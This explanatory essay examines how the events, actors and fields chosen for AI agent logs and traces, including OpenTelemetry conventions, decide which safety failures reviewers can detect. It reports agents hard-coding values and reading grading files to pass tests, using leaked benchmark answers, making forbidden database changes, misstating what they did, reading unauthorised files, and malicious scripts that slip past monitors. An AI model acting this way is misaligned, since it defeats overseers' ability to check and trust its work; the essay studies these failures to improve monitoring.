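# How the choice of events, actors and interactions in AI agent logs decides which safety failures can be seen

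## What an agent log records, and three ways a failure can be missing from it

A language model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. A tool is an action the software carries out when the model's output calls for it, such as running a shell command, searching the web, changing a file or sending a message to another agent. The software sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model writes a call to one of them, and the software executes the call, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or the software reaches a limit. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to finish.

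Developers mostly learn what happened in an agent's run afterwards, from a log. The usual log is the trajectory, which is the agent software's own record of reasoning, actions and results in order. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes the trajectories of coding agents such as Codex as sequences of triples, each made of a thought, an action such as a shell command, and whatever the environment returned.

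A trace has more structure. It consists of timed entries called spans, for example one for each model call or tool call, and each span links to the entry that caused it. In *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026), every record carries a timestamp, its own span identifier and a trace identifier that it shares with related records. Spans nest inside one another, so a reader can work back from a database query to the agent step that produced it.

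Even a modest run produces a lot to write down. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives the example of one task from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, which may involve dozens of file reads, shell commands and reasoning steps; an agent that processes a loan application might make hundreds of calls to other programs. Somebody has to decide what goes into the log and in what form. Those decisions answer three questions: what is one event, who acted, and what links one act to another. A log's event ontology is its set of answers. (In philosophy an ontology is an inventory of what there is; here it is an inventory of what a record can contain.)

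Suppose a company gives agent A a folder of supplier invoices on Monday and asks for a list of those that do not match the payments. The folder contains a helper script, `reconcile.py`, and A runs it. To match names to bank accounts, the script opens a payroll file outside the task folder that nobody had cleared A to use. It prints the names but not where they came from. A then writes a note saying that supplier 17's account is in a private person's name. It leaves the note in a shared store, a directory that all the company's agents can read and write. On Tuesday agent B, whose task is to decide the order of the week's payments, reads the note and moves supplier 17 to the end of the queue. Tests check A's list for errors and B's file for missing payments, and both tasks pass.

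How much of this a log would contain depends on its event ontology. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security evaluation for agents, represents a trajectory as a sequence of four types of event: user queries, tool calls with their arguments, tool results and agent replies. Under this scheme, B's reading of the note becomes a tool call followed by a tool result. There is no type for a message from another agent, so A's note has the same type as any other tool result. The script's reading of the payroll file is not an event unless the script prints something about it.

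The broader logging system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records the complete text assembled before each model call, every tool definition and tool call, each time a stored memory is selected or modified, and any changes to files in the workspace. With this log, an investigator could see A's note in the text that B's model received just before it reordered the payments. The payroll file would still be missing from A's side of the log for two reasons: the script read the file without changing it, and the file was outside the workspace.

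### One act under many descriptions

Philosophers faced this problem of how to count actions long before agent logs existed. In an example of Donald Davidson's, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that someone is home.

In Davidson's view, the man performed one action, which can be described in four ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains that an act can also be described by its consequences. Joel Feinberg called this the "accordion effect", because the description can be stretched to include alerting the prowler or squeezed down to moving a finger. Whether the man acted intentionally depends on the description. He intentionally turned on the light but did not intentionally alert the prowler, though on Davidson's account these are the same act.

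Jaegwon Kim counts differently. For Kim an event is an object's having a property at a time, written $[x, P, t]$, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* gives the condition for two of them to be the same:

$$[x, P, t] = [y, Q, t'] \quad\text{if and only if}\quad x = y,\ P = Q \text{ and } t = t'$$

Flipping a switch and turning on a light are different properties, since people sometimes flip a switch and no light comes on. So the man's flipping the switch and his turning on the light are two events. The standard example in this literature is Brutus's stabbing and killing of Caesar, which Davidson counts as one event and Kim counts as two.

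The course notes *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004) give decent arguments on both sides. Counting one flick of a finger as a long list of acts seems extravagant, and if the acts are identical, that also explains why they are so closely related. But identical things share all their properties. If John kills Smith by pulling a trigger, pulling the trigger made the gun go off, but it sounds wrong to say that the killing did. John also killed Smith by pulling the trigger and did not pull the trigger by killing Smith, and nothing can stand in a one-way relation to itself. Davidson's side can reply that the killing did make the gun go off, even though it sounds odd to say so.

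Neither camp has a simple rule for counting events. Davidson first proposed that events are identical when they have the same causes and effects, which is circular, because causes and effects are themselves events. He later proposed that events are identical when they occur at the same place and time, but this has the awkward result that a metal ball's warming and its spinning during the same minute are one event. In *The Constitution of Events*, Jones (2013) rejects both camps' answers and argues that, in the right circumstances, the stabbing comes to constitute the killing while remaining distinct from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002), some philosophers think the question is largely about how we talk and that no metaphysical theory could settle it.

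The designer of a log doesn't have to settle whether Davidson or Kim is right about what counts as one event, but still has to choose a description. Suppose an agent runs a script that accesses payroll data, and the log entry reads "ran `reconcile.py`, exit code 0" (the code for a program that finished normally). If Davidson is right, running the script and accessing the data are one act, and the entry describes it in a way that doesn't help someone concerned about payroll data. If Kim is right, they are two events, and the log has left one out. Either way, the reader can't tell from the entry that the agent accessed the data. The two views do differ in how many actions they count, so any rate of misbehaviour depends on an assumption about how to count both the improper actions and the total.

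Kim also suggests that the properties that define events may be best picked out relative to a theory, as the ones that appear in its laws. Similarly, the events in a log are defined relative to a purpose. Engineers who want to find slow or broken steps will define events with durations and error codes, and anyone who reads the log to look for a different problem has to use those categories.

Some descriptions of an act also depend on facts outside it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that a tool history may contain a sent message but omit which request authorised the recipient, which policy permitted the message, or who can retract it. Whether an act was unauthorised depends on what was permitted, so a log without the permissions cannot show it. A description can also mislead about what the agent knew. The entry "A read payroll data" would be true on the accordion principle, but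 misleading if nothing in the model's input indicated what the script would open. The safest record here includes both the command and the file access, and links them.

### When two different runs leave the same record

Let $X$ be the set of executions that could occur, and let $L$ be the function that takes each execution to the record it leaves. Let $F$ be the executions that contain the failure in question. Then the failure is visible only if

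$$L(x) \neq L(y) \quad \text{for every } x \in F \text{ and every } y \in X \setminus F.$$

In words: no execution with the failure may leave the same record as an execution without it. Call this the visibility condition. Bühler and colleagues supply a case that breaks it, a script called `sync_cache.sh` that an attacker has slipped into an agent's instructions for checking citations. Set beside a harmless twin, it looks like this:

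- The script checks the citations. Trajectory: `scripts/sync_cache.sh`, exit 0.
- The script uploads the user's private login keys to an outside server, then checks the citations. Trajectory: `scripts/sync_cache.sh`, exit 0.

No detector that has only the trajectory can tell these runs apart, whether it is a person, a rule or another language model, because the trajectory is the same in each. Bühler and colleagues separate them by recording system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to a host. The recorded calls show that the harmful script opens the file `id_rsa`, a private key, and then connects to `drop.example.net`.

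Similarly, in the invoice case, a version of `reconcile.py` that took the names from bank statements inside the task folder could print the same lines as the version that opened the payroll file.

The condition depends on $X$. If A runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, that doesn't contain the payroll file, then no possible execution reads the file, and the one-line record is enough to rule out that failure. Restricting what an agent can do can therefore sometimes replace logging what it did. The condition also depends on $F$, so someone must define the failure well enough to sort executions into those that contain it and those that don't. Whether a score built on that definition measures what people care about is a question of construct validity.

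This condition is also strict. In practice, a record may be consistent both with a run that contains the failure and with one that doesn't, yet still make one of them more likely, as when a script that normally takes two seconds takes forty. Such a record is useful, but only as grounds for suspicion. Summarizing a log cannot help distinguish two runs whose full records are the same, and it may produce the same summary for two runs whose full records differ.

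AlSayyad and colleagues also treat logging as a function, $L(S\!:\!E\!:\!C) \rightarrow R$. It takes an event's content $E$, its context $C$ and a "surface" $S$ (whether the event belongs to the agent's reasoning, its method calls or its dealings with outside systems) and returns a structured record $R$. This is useful for specifying a format, but the function applies only after somebody has divided the run into events. The visibility condition has to start from the whole execution, because the payroll file dropped out during that division.

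### Unrecorded, unclassified and unreviewed failures

In three different situations, a developer can truthfully report that nobody found a violation in the logs. The invoice case can lead to any of the three, depending on which record the company kept and who looked at it.

| What happened | In the agents' trajectories | In a record of system calls |
|---|---|---|
| A runs `reconcile.py` | The command and its printed output | The start of the program |
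| The script opens the payroll file | Nothing | The file's path and the process that opened it |
| A writes the note | The command, with the note's text | The note's path, without its text |
| B reads the note | The command and the text, in B's trajectory only | The note's path, without its text |
| The note changes B's ordering of payments | Perhaps a mention in B's reasoning, with no link to A's run | The same path on two days |

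If the company kept only trajectories, the reading of the payroll file is an unrecorded failure. It left no trace in the log, so no later review of the log can find it. The company has to address this before the run, by recording lower-level events or tightening the sandbox. After the run, it can find the failure only if another system, such as the file server, kept its own record.

The note is a different matter. Its full text sits in A's trajectory, filed as a write to a directory among many other writes. If the company's categories include "deleted files" and "contacted an unknown host" but nothing for passing information to another agent, this is an unclassified failure. (Agents do use such channels: OpenAI's communicated through a package repository, a store of reusable code, in 2026.)

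Bühler and colleagues ran an agent 25 times with instructions that pointed it to malicious scripts, and it carried out the harmful behaviour in 18 of those runs. Their rules flagged 14 of the 18. All four misses were the same attack, in which a script added a hostile address to the settings of Git, the program developers use to share code. They monitored system calls throughout, but the change matched no rule because it stayed inside the permitted workspace and didn't use the network.

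Developers can catch an unclassified failure by adding a new category and applying it to the old records, but only if those records still exist. AgentSpy separates collection from analysis, so developers can replace an analysis and rerun it on the stored files without running the agent again. If a monitor stores only its alerts, there is no lasting record of anything its rules missed. New categories also cause false alarms. Bühler and colleagues point out that adding an address to Git is harmful only in some tasks. Most notes in a shared store are presumably harmless too.

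Suppose instead that the company recorded system calls, and a rule raised an alert on Monday when the script opened the payroll file. The alert went to a dashboard that the engineers use for crashes, and the person responsible for payroll never saw it. This is an unreviewed failure, because the system recorded and flagged it but nobody with the power to respond examined or understood it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* finds the conditions for such failures in several of the agent systems it examined. Those systems offered technically detailed trajectories but no equivalent record for the person whose work, account or transaction had changed.

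More logging doesn't help when nobody reviews the failure, and it may make things worse. It lengthens the queue of alerts and, as the same paper warns, exposes private records to developers and auditors who don't need them. In the invoice case, A's trajectory now also contains the names from the payroll file. The company lacks a named person who receives the alert, can understand it, and has the authority to stop B before Tuesday's payments go out.

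## Stating what is to be measured, and why a passing score is not enough

Suppose the company in the invoice case wants to tell its auditor that its agents stayed within their authority all week. It is better to start by asking what would make that claim false. An agent might have read a file it wasn't cleared to read, changed a record without the required approval, or passed information to someone who had no right to it. To check the claim, the company needs a log that would include such events, along with the rules that make them improper. Finding no blocked commands or error codes in its existing logs is not enough, because those counts are meant to help engineers find broken steps.

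Social scientists have worked on this problem for much longer, because they study things like democracy and anxiety that no instrument reads directly.

### From a claim to a score

In a 2001 article on measurement validity, the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier divide measurement into four levels. The background concept is the loose collection of meanings people attach to a word such as "democracy". The systematized concept is the explicit definition a researcher adopts, for example that a democracy holds contested elections in which nearly all adults can vote. Indicators are procedures for classifying cases, such as checking whether a sitting government has ever lost an election. Scores are the results for each case. They call a measurement valid when its scores can be sensibly interpreted in terms of the systematized concept. Arguments about the background concept are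 separate from questions of validity, and better data won't settle them.

The claim "the agent stayed within its authority" can go through the same levels. As a background concept, authority is vague. A had access in the sense that the operating system let its script open the payroll file, but it lacked authority in the sense that nobody had cleared it to use payroll data. Some people would add that an agent should respect the spirit of its instructions, or do only what the finance manager would have agreed to. People may also disagree about whether A exceeded its authority if it had no way to know what the script would open.

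A systematized concept has to take sides. One workable version is that a run stayed within authority if someone entitled to give permission had permitted every read, write and message that the agent, or any program it started, carried out. Let $E(r)$ be the set of these acts in run $r$, let $t(e)$ be the time of act $e$, and let $P_t$ be the set of acts with permission at time $t$. The run stayed within authority if and only if

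$$e \in P_{t(e)} \quad \text{for every } e \in E(r).$$

Under this definition, what a script does counts but intentions do not, so a breach is not evidence that the agent meant harm. Required steps are included as conditions on permissions, such as "may pay a supplier after a manager has confirmed". An agent that does nothing all week stays fully within its authority, because $E(r)$ is empty.

The company then has several possible indicators. Here is how A's run on Monday might score on four of them:

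| Indicator | A's score | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on the finished list of invoices | Pass | Ignores everything A read or sent |
| Calls to tools that A was not allowed to use | 0 | A was allowed to use the shell, and the shell can do almost anything |
| Files outside the task folder that A or its scripts opened | 61 | Sixty are code libraries and settings files that any script opens |
| The same count, leaving out a list of harmless files | 1 | Misses the note to B, and depends on the list being right |

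Adcock and Collier also expect analysts to move back up the levels when a result looks odd. After seeing the sixty library files, the company would refine its indicator, which takes it from the third row to the fourth. A's note is a harder case because A had permission to write to the shared store, but presumably not to put a fact from the payroll file there. To catch that, the company has to return to its definition and decide whether permission to write depends on where the content came from.

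### Evidence that a score measures the right thing

The company needs the last indicator because it doesn't know the true number of breaches, so it can't validate the indicator against that number. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl addressed this difficulty in 1955, in the paper that made "construct validity" a standard term. A construct is a property, such as anxiety, for which nobody has a fully adequate direct measure. They proposed spelling out a theory of how the construct relates to other things, deriving predictions about the scores, and testing them. They called this web of relations a nomological network. When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault, and the failure alone isn't enough to tell which.

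In the invoice case, if the count of file openings measures unauthorised reading, it should rise when the company plants a script that opens a forbidden file. It should fall to zero in a sandbox that has no forbidden files, and it shouldn't change when a script only prints more text.

Samuel Messick, another psychologist, described two main ways for a measure to go wrong. In construct under-representation, the measure is too narrow and leaves out part of the construct, as the tests on A's list leave out everything A read. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores change for reasons unrelated to the construct, as the raw file count changes with the number of code libraries. Analysts can often remove irrelevant variance afterwards with a better rule, but they can't repair under-representation that began with an event missing from the log, because the visibility condition fails.

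Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this theory into computing in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They pointed out that many systems infer something unobservable, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, from observable stand-ins, such as arrest records, and that a mismatch between the two can cause harm. The evidence they ask for includes whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct, and what happens once people start using it. Use can have effects with agent logs too. If a manager judges teams by the number of files their agents open outside the task folder, the teams may lower their count by copying more files into the folder.

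Consistency is different from validity and much easier to achieve. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran customer-service agents through 2,160 conversations and scored each one in several ways, including with an LLM judge, a language model that reads the transcript and returns pass or fail. When the judge scored the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with a check of the final database in only 56.2% of conversations, when two coin flips would agree half the time. The judge was consistent, but it often measured something different from what the database check measured.

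Developers of AI benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) have begun to adopt these ideas. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 conference articles on language-model benchmarks and produced a checklist for construct validity. It warns that weak links between tasks and the properties they are supposed to measure can misdirect research and policy. Agents add a complication that doesn't arise in such reviews of models, because a single score has to represent a long sequence of actions.

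### One event per run

A task-success score is the coarsest event ontology a log can have, because it treats the whole run as one event and records only whether it succeeded. $L(x)$ therefore takes only two values.

τ-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, scores customer-service agents roughly this way. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database, makes changes and is supposed to follow a written policy. Afterwards, a program compares the final database with the correct one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried an agent that returned nothing but empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, which passed 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse, so the correct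 final database is the same as the starting one, and an agent that does nothing passes.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions for a sound agent benchmark. Task validity requires that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the capability being tested. Outcome validity requires that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. They count the idle agent's passes as a failure of task validity, because it passed without knowing anything about airline tickets. That seems right if a pass is meant to show that the agent can apply ticketing rules. But if a pass is meant to show only that the agent made no improper changes to the database, the idle agent's passes are correct.

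Benchmarks other than τ-bench have this problem too. Of the ten agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. They also used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests agents' ability to attack software, and this reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

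τ-bench has had several rounds of repairs, mostly to individual tasks. *SABER* (2025) found contradictory booking policies and unclear instructions and released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read agents' logs and found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. Nine contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they dropped these tasks, the average chance that an agent would succeed in all of five attempts went from 20.8% to 40.0%. So the outcome score had been too generous to the idle agent and too harsh on working ones. The Princeton leaderboard page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* offers a subset of 26 airline tasks without known problems.

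In March 2026, Sierra adopted many outside fixes in its next version. Its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement mentions corrected answers and tighter evaluation criteria. But according to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), that month's code still checks airline tasks by the final database and any required outputs. If a task requires no output and should leave the database unchanged, an agent that does nothing would still satisfy both checks.

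A benchmark score can fail to measure the model at all. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines ComtradeBench, a trade-data benchmark in which an agent must download many pages of records, retry after errors, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. The models Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. There were two causes. The scaffold, the software that runs the model in its loop, did the retrying and removed the duplicates itself. The scorer checked the form of the submission and the agent's own account of it, but never compared the records with the true ones. Invented records with a tidy report scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct records, while correct records with a contradictory report lost 0.398.

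When Zhang and colleagues let the models make those decisions and scored the records against the truth, eight models scored from 0 to 0.974. Neither change would have been enough alone. If the scaffold still made those decisions, even a perfect scorer would measure the scaffold instead of the models. They kept the old scorer as the released benchmark's default so that it could be studied. Anyone quoting a ComtradeBench score therefore needs to say which scorer produced it.

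They also state a condition that carries over to safety claims. Let $D_{\text{claimed}}$ be the decisions that a score is supposed to be about, and $D_{\text{model}}$ the decisions that the scaffold leaves to the model. A claim about the model makes sense only if

$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}.$$

If the agent software blocks every attempt to delete a file, a week without deletions is evidence that the system as a whole prevents deletions, which may be all the company needs. It is no evidence that the model would have left the files alone without the block.

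### Successes that broke the rules

Transcripts can show behaviour that final scores miss. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. They analysed 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks using Docent, a tool in which a language model searches transcripts for behaviour that matches a written description. Some agents had written plausible values directly into their code to pass the tests. In eight cases, agents solving web-research tasks came across the benchmark's answers online.

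The choice of event matters even here, because in two of the published examples the agent found an answer but did not use it. If a log recorded only "opened the page with the answers", a reader could not tell these two cases from cheating.

Kapoor and colleagues also found costly mistakes in airline tasks, such as charging the wrong credit card or booking business class for a customer who wanted economy. The final-state check would count many of these as ordinary failures and score them zero, the same as an agent that politely gives up. Success scores therefore hide differences among failures, as well as misconduct in runs that pass.

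These airline examples all come from one agent, whose instructions contained actual test tasks. The team discovered the leak through its own log analysis and excluded the agent. The leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* dates the agent's removal to 8 December 2025. The examples still show what agents can do, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents do it. The Docent results don't give a full count either. People who checked samples of 31 to 49 flagged transcripts confirmed 87% to 100% of the flags, but they did not measure how many cases the tool had missed.

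Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, did estimate a rate. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, four times per task, and had GPT-5 judge each transcript on six points. Four concern procedure: whether the agent's actions complied with the policy, whether it described the policy correctly, whether it reported data accurately, and whether it had really done what it told the customer. The other two are whether it respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. If $U$ is 1 for a run that τ-bench counts as a success and each $I_j$ is 1 when the run passes a point, the stricter score is

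$$U' = U \cdot I_1 \cdot I_2 \cdots I_6 .$$

A single violation turns a success into a failure. Cao and colleagues call such cases "corrupt successes".

| Model | Retail: original score | Retail: stricter score | Airline: original score | Airline: stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

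Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. In retail, Mistral went from beating Kimi to trailing it. Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 airline cases flagged as corrupt and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them.

These figures are still not rates of unauthorised action, because an agent can fail the stricter score by misstating a baggage rule as well as by making a forbidden refund. In the airline domain, forbidden or non-compliant actions made up 35% of GPT-5's errors and 24% of Mistral's. To measure how often agents exceed their authority, evaluators should use the policy-compliance score by itself. The manual check covered only the cases the judge had flagged, and the judge was one of the three models under test.

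*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs (83%) with a perfect score on τ²-bench, τ-bench's successor, contained at least one procedural violation. But in 449 of the 723 violations across all the Claude runs, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which broke the protocol but probably harmed nobody. The 83% figure may be a fine measure of rule-following, but as a measure of danger it has a lot of construct-irrelevant variance.

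A narrower audit by Rabinovich and colleagues, cited by Im, comes closer to the question of authority. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the database broke the policy even though the final database was correct. Bühler and colleagues also found coding agent runs that passed every test after reading the benchmark's grading files. An outcome score can't rule out such corrupt successes, though their share depends heavily on which rules count.

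### When an outcome score is enough

Outcome scores have advantages. They take little work to compute, and two people who run the same check on the same database get the same answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives this consistency as a reason for using τ-bench, since comparing databases removes subjective judgment from the scoring. Outcome scores also don't depend on which method the agent used. If A had matched the invoices without running `reconcile.py`, a reviewer with a checklist of expected steps might have marked it down, even though its route was safer.

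The tone of a conversation also has little effect on a final-state check. In one of Im's examples, a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends pleasantly. The LLM judge passes the run, but the database check fails it because the reservation is gone.

Im tested this more systematically with a simple rule that checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred. Two people independently labelled 120 conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The simple rule caught all 11. The LLM judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the setup, even when it had the policy document or the full transcript. A stronger judge still passed 6. When that judge also had the policy, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations.

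Eleven cases are not many, and the rule relies on a record of whether each task called for a change, which a company usually lacks. The rule also can't detect a change to the wrong booking when the task called for some change. Still, the result is a good argument against replacing outcome checks with a model that reads transcripts. The event that mattered was a write to the database, and a program could check for it directly.

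Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that a lucky or dangerous success may not survive a small change in conditions. They are answering the objection that only outcomes matter in the real world, so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. In their data, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores for repeated success on τ-bench, but simulated customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy.

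Their reply works for claims about future behaviour but is weaker for claims about the final state itself. If the company wants to know whether Monday's list of invoices is correct, checking the list is enough, and A's reasoning adds little. The same holds for some safety claims, such as "no agent deleted a customer's booking", if the check covers the whole database and not only the part the task was about. Outcome scores are also useful for comparing models that run in the same scaffold on the same tasks, as long as nobody reads the comparison as a ranking of safety.

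Outcome checks are not enough when the harm leaves the final state unchanged. Reading a payroll file doesn't alter it. A message that leaks a name leaves the database as it was, and so does a forbidden change that the agent reverses before the end. Skipping a required confirmation makes no difference to the final state if the customer would have said yes. More runs with the same outcome check won't reveal these failures, because the check leaves out the same information every time.

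Replacing the outcome check with full logs also has drawbacks. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that long logs usually need a language model to read them, and that model may be inaccurate. They argue that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than doing the task. That is plausible when the log contains the relevant event, but Im's judges had the full conversation and still missed forbidden changes. It is sensible to keep the outcome check for what it can establish and add fields (named slots in a log entry, such as "recipient") for the failures it can't detect.

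### Which fields each failure needs

Most of these failures are mismatches between two things, so a log needs to contain both. For their procedure checks, Cao and colleagues divide an agent's actions into reads, writes and messages, and compare them with the policy and with what the agent's tools returned. To tell whether an agent reported a price accurately, for example, a reviewer needs both the message to the customer and the database result that came before it.

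Im's study illustrates what can happen when a field is missing. Some agents had safeguards that checked the evidence before each change to the database, but these did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the runs Im traced, the safeguards rejected valid requests because the summary of evidence they relied on had dropped the order's status and the customer's authentication.

Bühler and colleagues also distinguish prohibitions from obligations. One event is enough to show that an agent broke a prohibition, such as "never read a private key". A missed obligation produces no event, so a reviewer can detect it only by waiting until the run ends and comparing the log with a list of what should have happened. The table applies both ideas to the failures in this section.

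| Failure | What the log must contain |
|---|---|
| The agent left work undone | The steps or outputs that the task requires, and those that the agent completed |
| It acted without permission | The act and its time, the permissions in force at that time, and who gave them |
| It read data it had no right to read | Reads as well as writes, including those by scripts, with the file or record and the process that opened it |
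| It made a forbidden change | Each write and its target, and whether the task called for that write |
| It made a forbidden change and then reversed it | Every write in order, with the values before and after |
| It sent information to the wrong party | The recipient, the channel and the content, with the content's source |
| It skipped a required confirmation | The rule that requires it, the customer's messages, and their order relative to the write |
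| It told a customer something false | The message, and the policy text and tool results the agent had received by then |
| It reported an action it never took | The message, and the calls that ran with their results |
| It used a leaked answer | The source of everything it retrieved, and the answer it submitted |
| The scaffold did the work that the score credits to the model | The component that made each decision |

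## What current trace formats can and cannot express

Few developers design a log from scratch. Most install a library that writes entries in an existing format, whose designers have already chosen which events to name and which fields to give them. A company that needs the fields in the table above therefore has to check whether its format includes them and whether its library records them.

The most widely shared vocabulary comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report their activity. It began adding conventions for generative AI in 2024. OpenInference is a rival vocabulary maintained by Arize, a company that sells monitoring software. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has its own log format. AgentTrace is the research framework with nested spans described earlier. The newest of the five is a draft event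 model that C. Pei of the Chinese Academy of Sciences submitted in July 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

### OpenTelemetry's operations and fields

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* field list names nine operations. Three get output from a model (`chat`, `text_completion` and `generate_content`), and two concern search (`embeddings` and `retrieval`). The other four are `create_agent`, `invoke_agent`, `invoke_workflow` and `execute_tool`. A library may make up its own name only when none of the nine applies. In the invoice case, agent A ran the script and wrote the note through the same shell tool, so both actions count as `execute_tool`.

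Spans form a tree. In the examples in Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, an `invoke_agent` span is at the top, with model and tool calls as its children. A tool may run on another server connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to attach tools to agents. That server's span joins the tree only if both sides pass the trace identifier along. Otherwise there are two unconnected traces. A parent link shows that one operation started another, but not that the output of one step influenced the next. A reader has to infer that from the order and content of the steps.

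How much content there is depends on the requirement levels. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sorts fields into required, conditionally required, recommended and opt-in:

| Span | Required | Required under a condition | Recommended | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | Operation, provider | Model name, conversation identifier, error type | Token counts, reason for stopping | Instructions, messages in and out, tool definitions |
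| Tool call | Operation | Error type | Tool name, call identifier | Arguments, result |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also calls for an agent's identifier, name and version only where they apply or are available. A trace could therefore follow the conventions and show little more than that an unidentified agent used a tool, though most traces would at least name the tool.

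OpenTelemetry gives decent reasons for leaving the content out, including storage costs, regulation and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data. Developers can record no content (the default), put it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the last option for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data. This is reasonable in the invoice case, because A's note concerns a private person's bank account.

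Whether a trace shows an error also depends on how the format defines one. OpenTelemetry's *Recording errors* defines an operation as failed if it throws an exception or returns an error in some other way, such as an error code. If the operation ends without an error, the library leaves the status field unset. `reconcile.py` opened the payroll file successfully, so its span has no error.

If the operating system had refused, and the script had caught the refusal and taken the names from bank statements instead, the shell call would still have ended normally. Under the same guidance, libraries should not record handled or retried errors on the operation's span. A developer would have to add a separate log entry for the handled error, as the project's sample code does. A safety reviewer would probably be more interested in a blocked attempt to read payroll data than in most crashes. Error status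 also can't identify the many violations in which the operation succeeded, because it only shows whether an operation worked.

### Is there a stable version?

Reports from mid-2026 disagree about whether the conventions are stable. Business Tech Navigator reported that the project had released a stable specification from its new repository. OpenObserve, a vendor, said some parts of the conventions were more stable than others.

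The project's own pages show no stable release. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* is a notice that the conventions are now in a separate repository and that nobody maintains the old page. The OpenTelemetry page for that repository lists no releases and has "TODO" where the schema's address should be. Boyu Wang of TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for routing AI traffic, checked the repository on 21 August and reported that it was still labelled "Development" and had no official release (*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, 2026). Wang also reported that version 1.42.0 of the core conventions had moved the definitions out. The confusion may come from the tables, which mix stable general fields such as `error.type` with generative-AI fields labelled "Development".

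In version 1.37, as Greptime recounts, OpenTelemetry replaced its design of one event per message with three fields that hold the instructions, the input messages and the output messages. The old events had flooded long conversations and were hard to query. Libraries built for version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep using the old format unless the user changes a setting. So two libraries can both follow OpenTelemetry while one records each message as an event and the other doesn't. The number of events per run could also drop after an upgrade even if the agent hasn't changed. Anyone who keeps such logs should store the version of the conventions with them.

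The vocabulary is also growing. In April 2026, *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation* (Krishnachaitanyakc, 2026) proposed `plan` as a new operation, on the grounds that planning has its own duration, error status and place in the tree. By August, Wang listed planning and memory operations among the current conventions. The reasons for adding `plan` are those of an engineer looking for slow or broken steps. Passing a note to another agent also takes time and can fail, so it might qualify on the same grounds, without a safety argument.

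### The invoice case as an OpenTelemetry trace

With the default settings, the two runs would look roughly like this:

```
trace 7f3a  (Monday)
invoke_agent invoice-checker
├── chat
├── execute_tool shell    call_1
├── chat
├── execute_tool shell    call_2
└── chat

trace c210  (Tuesday)
invoke_agent payment-planner
├── chat
├── execute_tool shell    call_3
├── chat
├── execute_tool shell    call_4
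└── chat
```

The payroll file, the note and the missing permission are all absent. `call_1` ran the script and `call_2` wrote the note, but a reader sees two shell calls that differ only in their identifiers and times. If the company turns on the opt-in fields, the first three calls gain some content:

```
call_1  arguments: python reconcile.py
        result:    Supplier 17: account holder J. Moss ...
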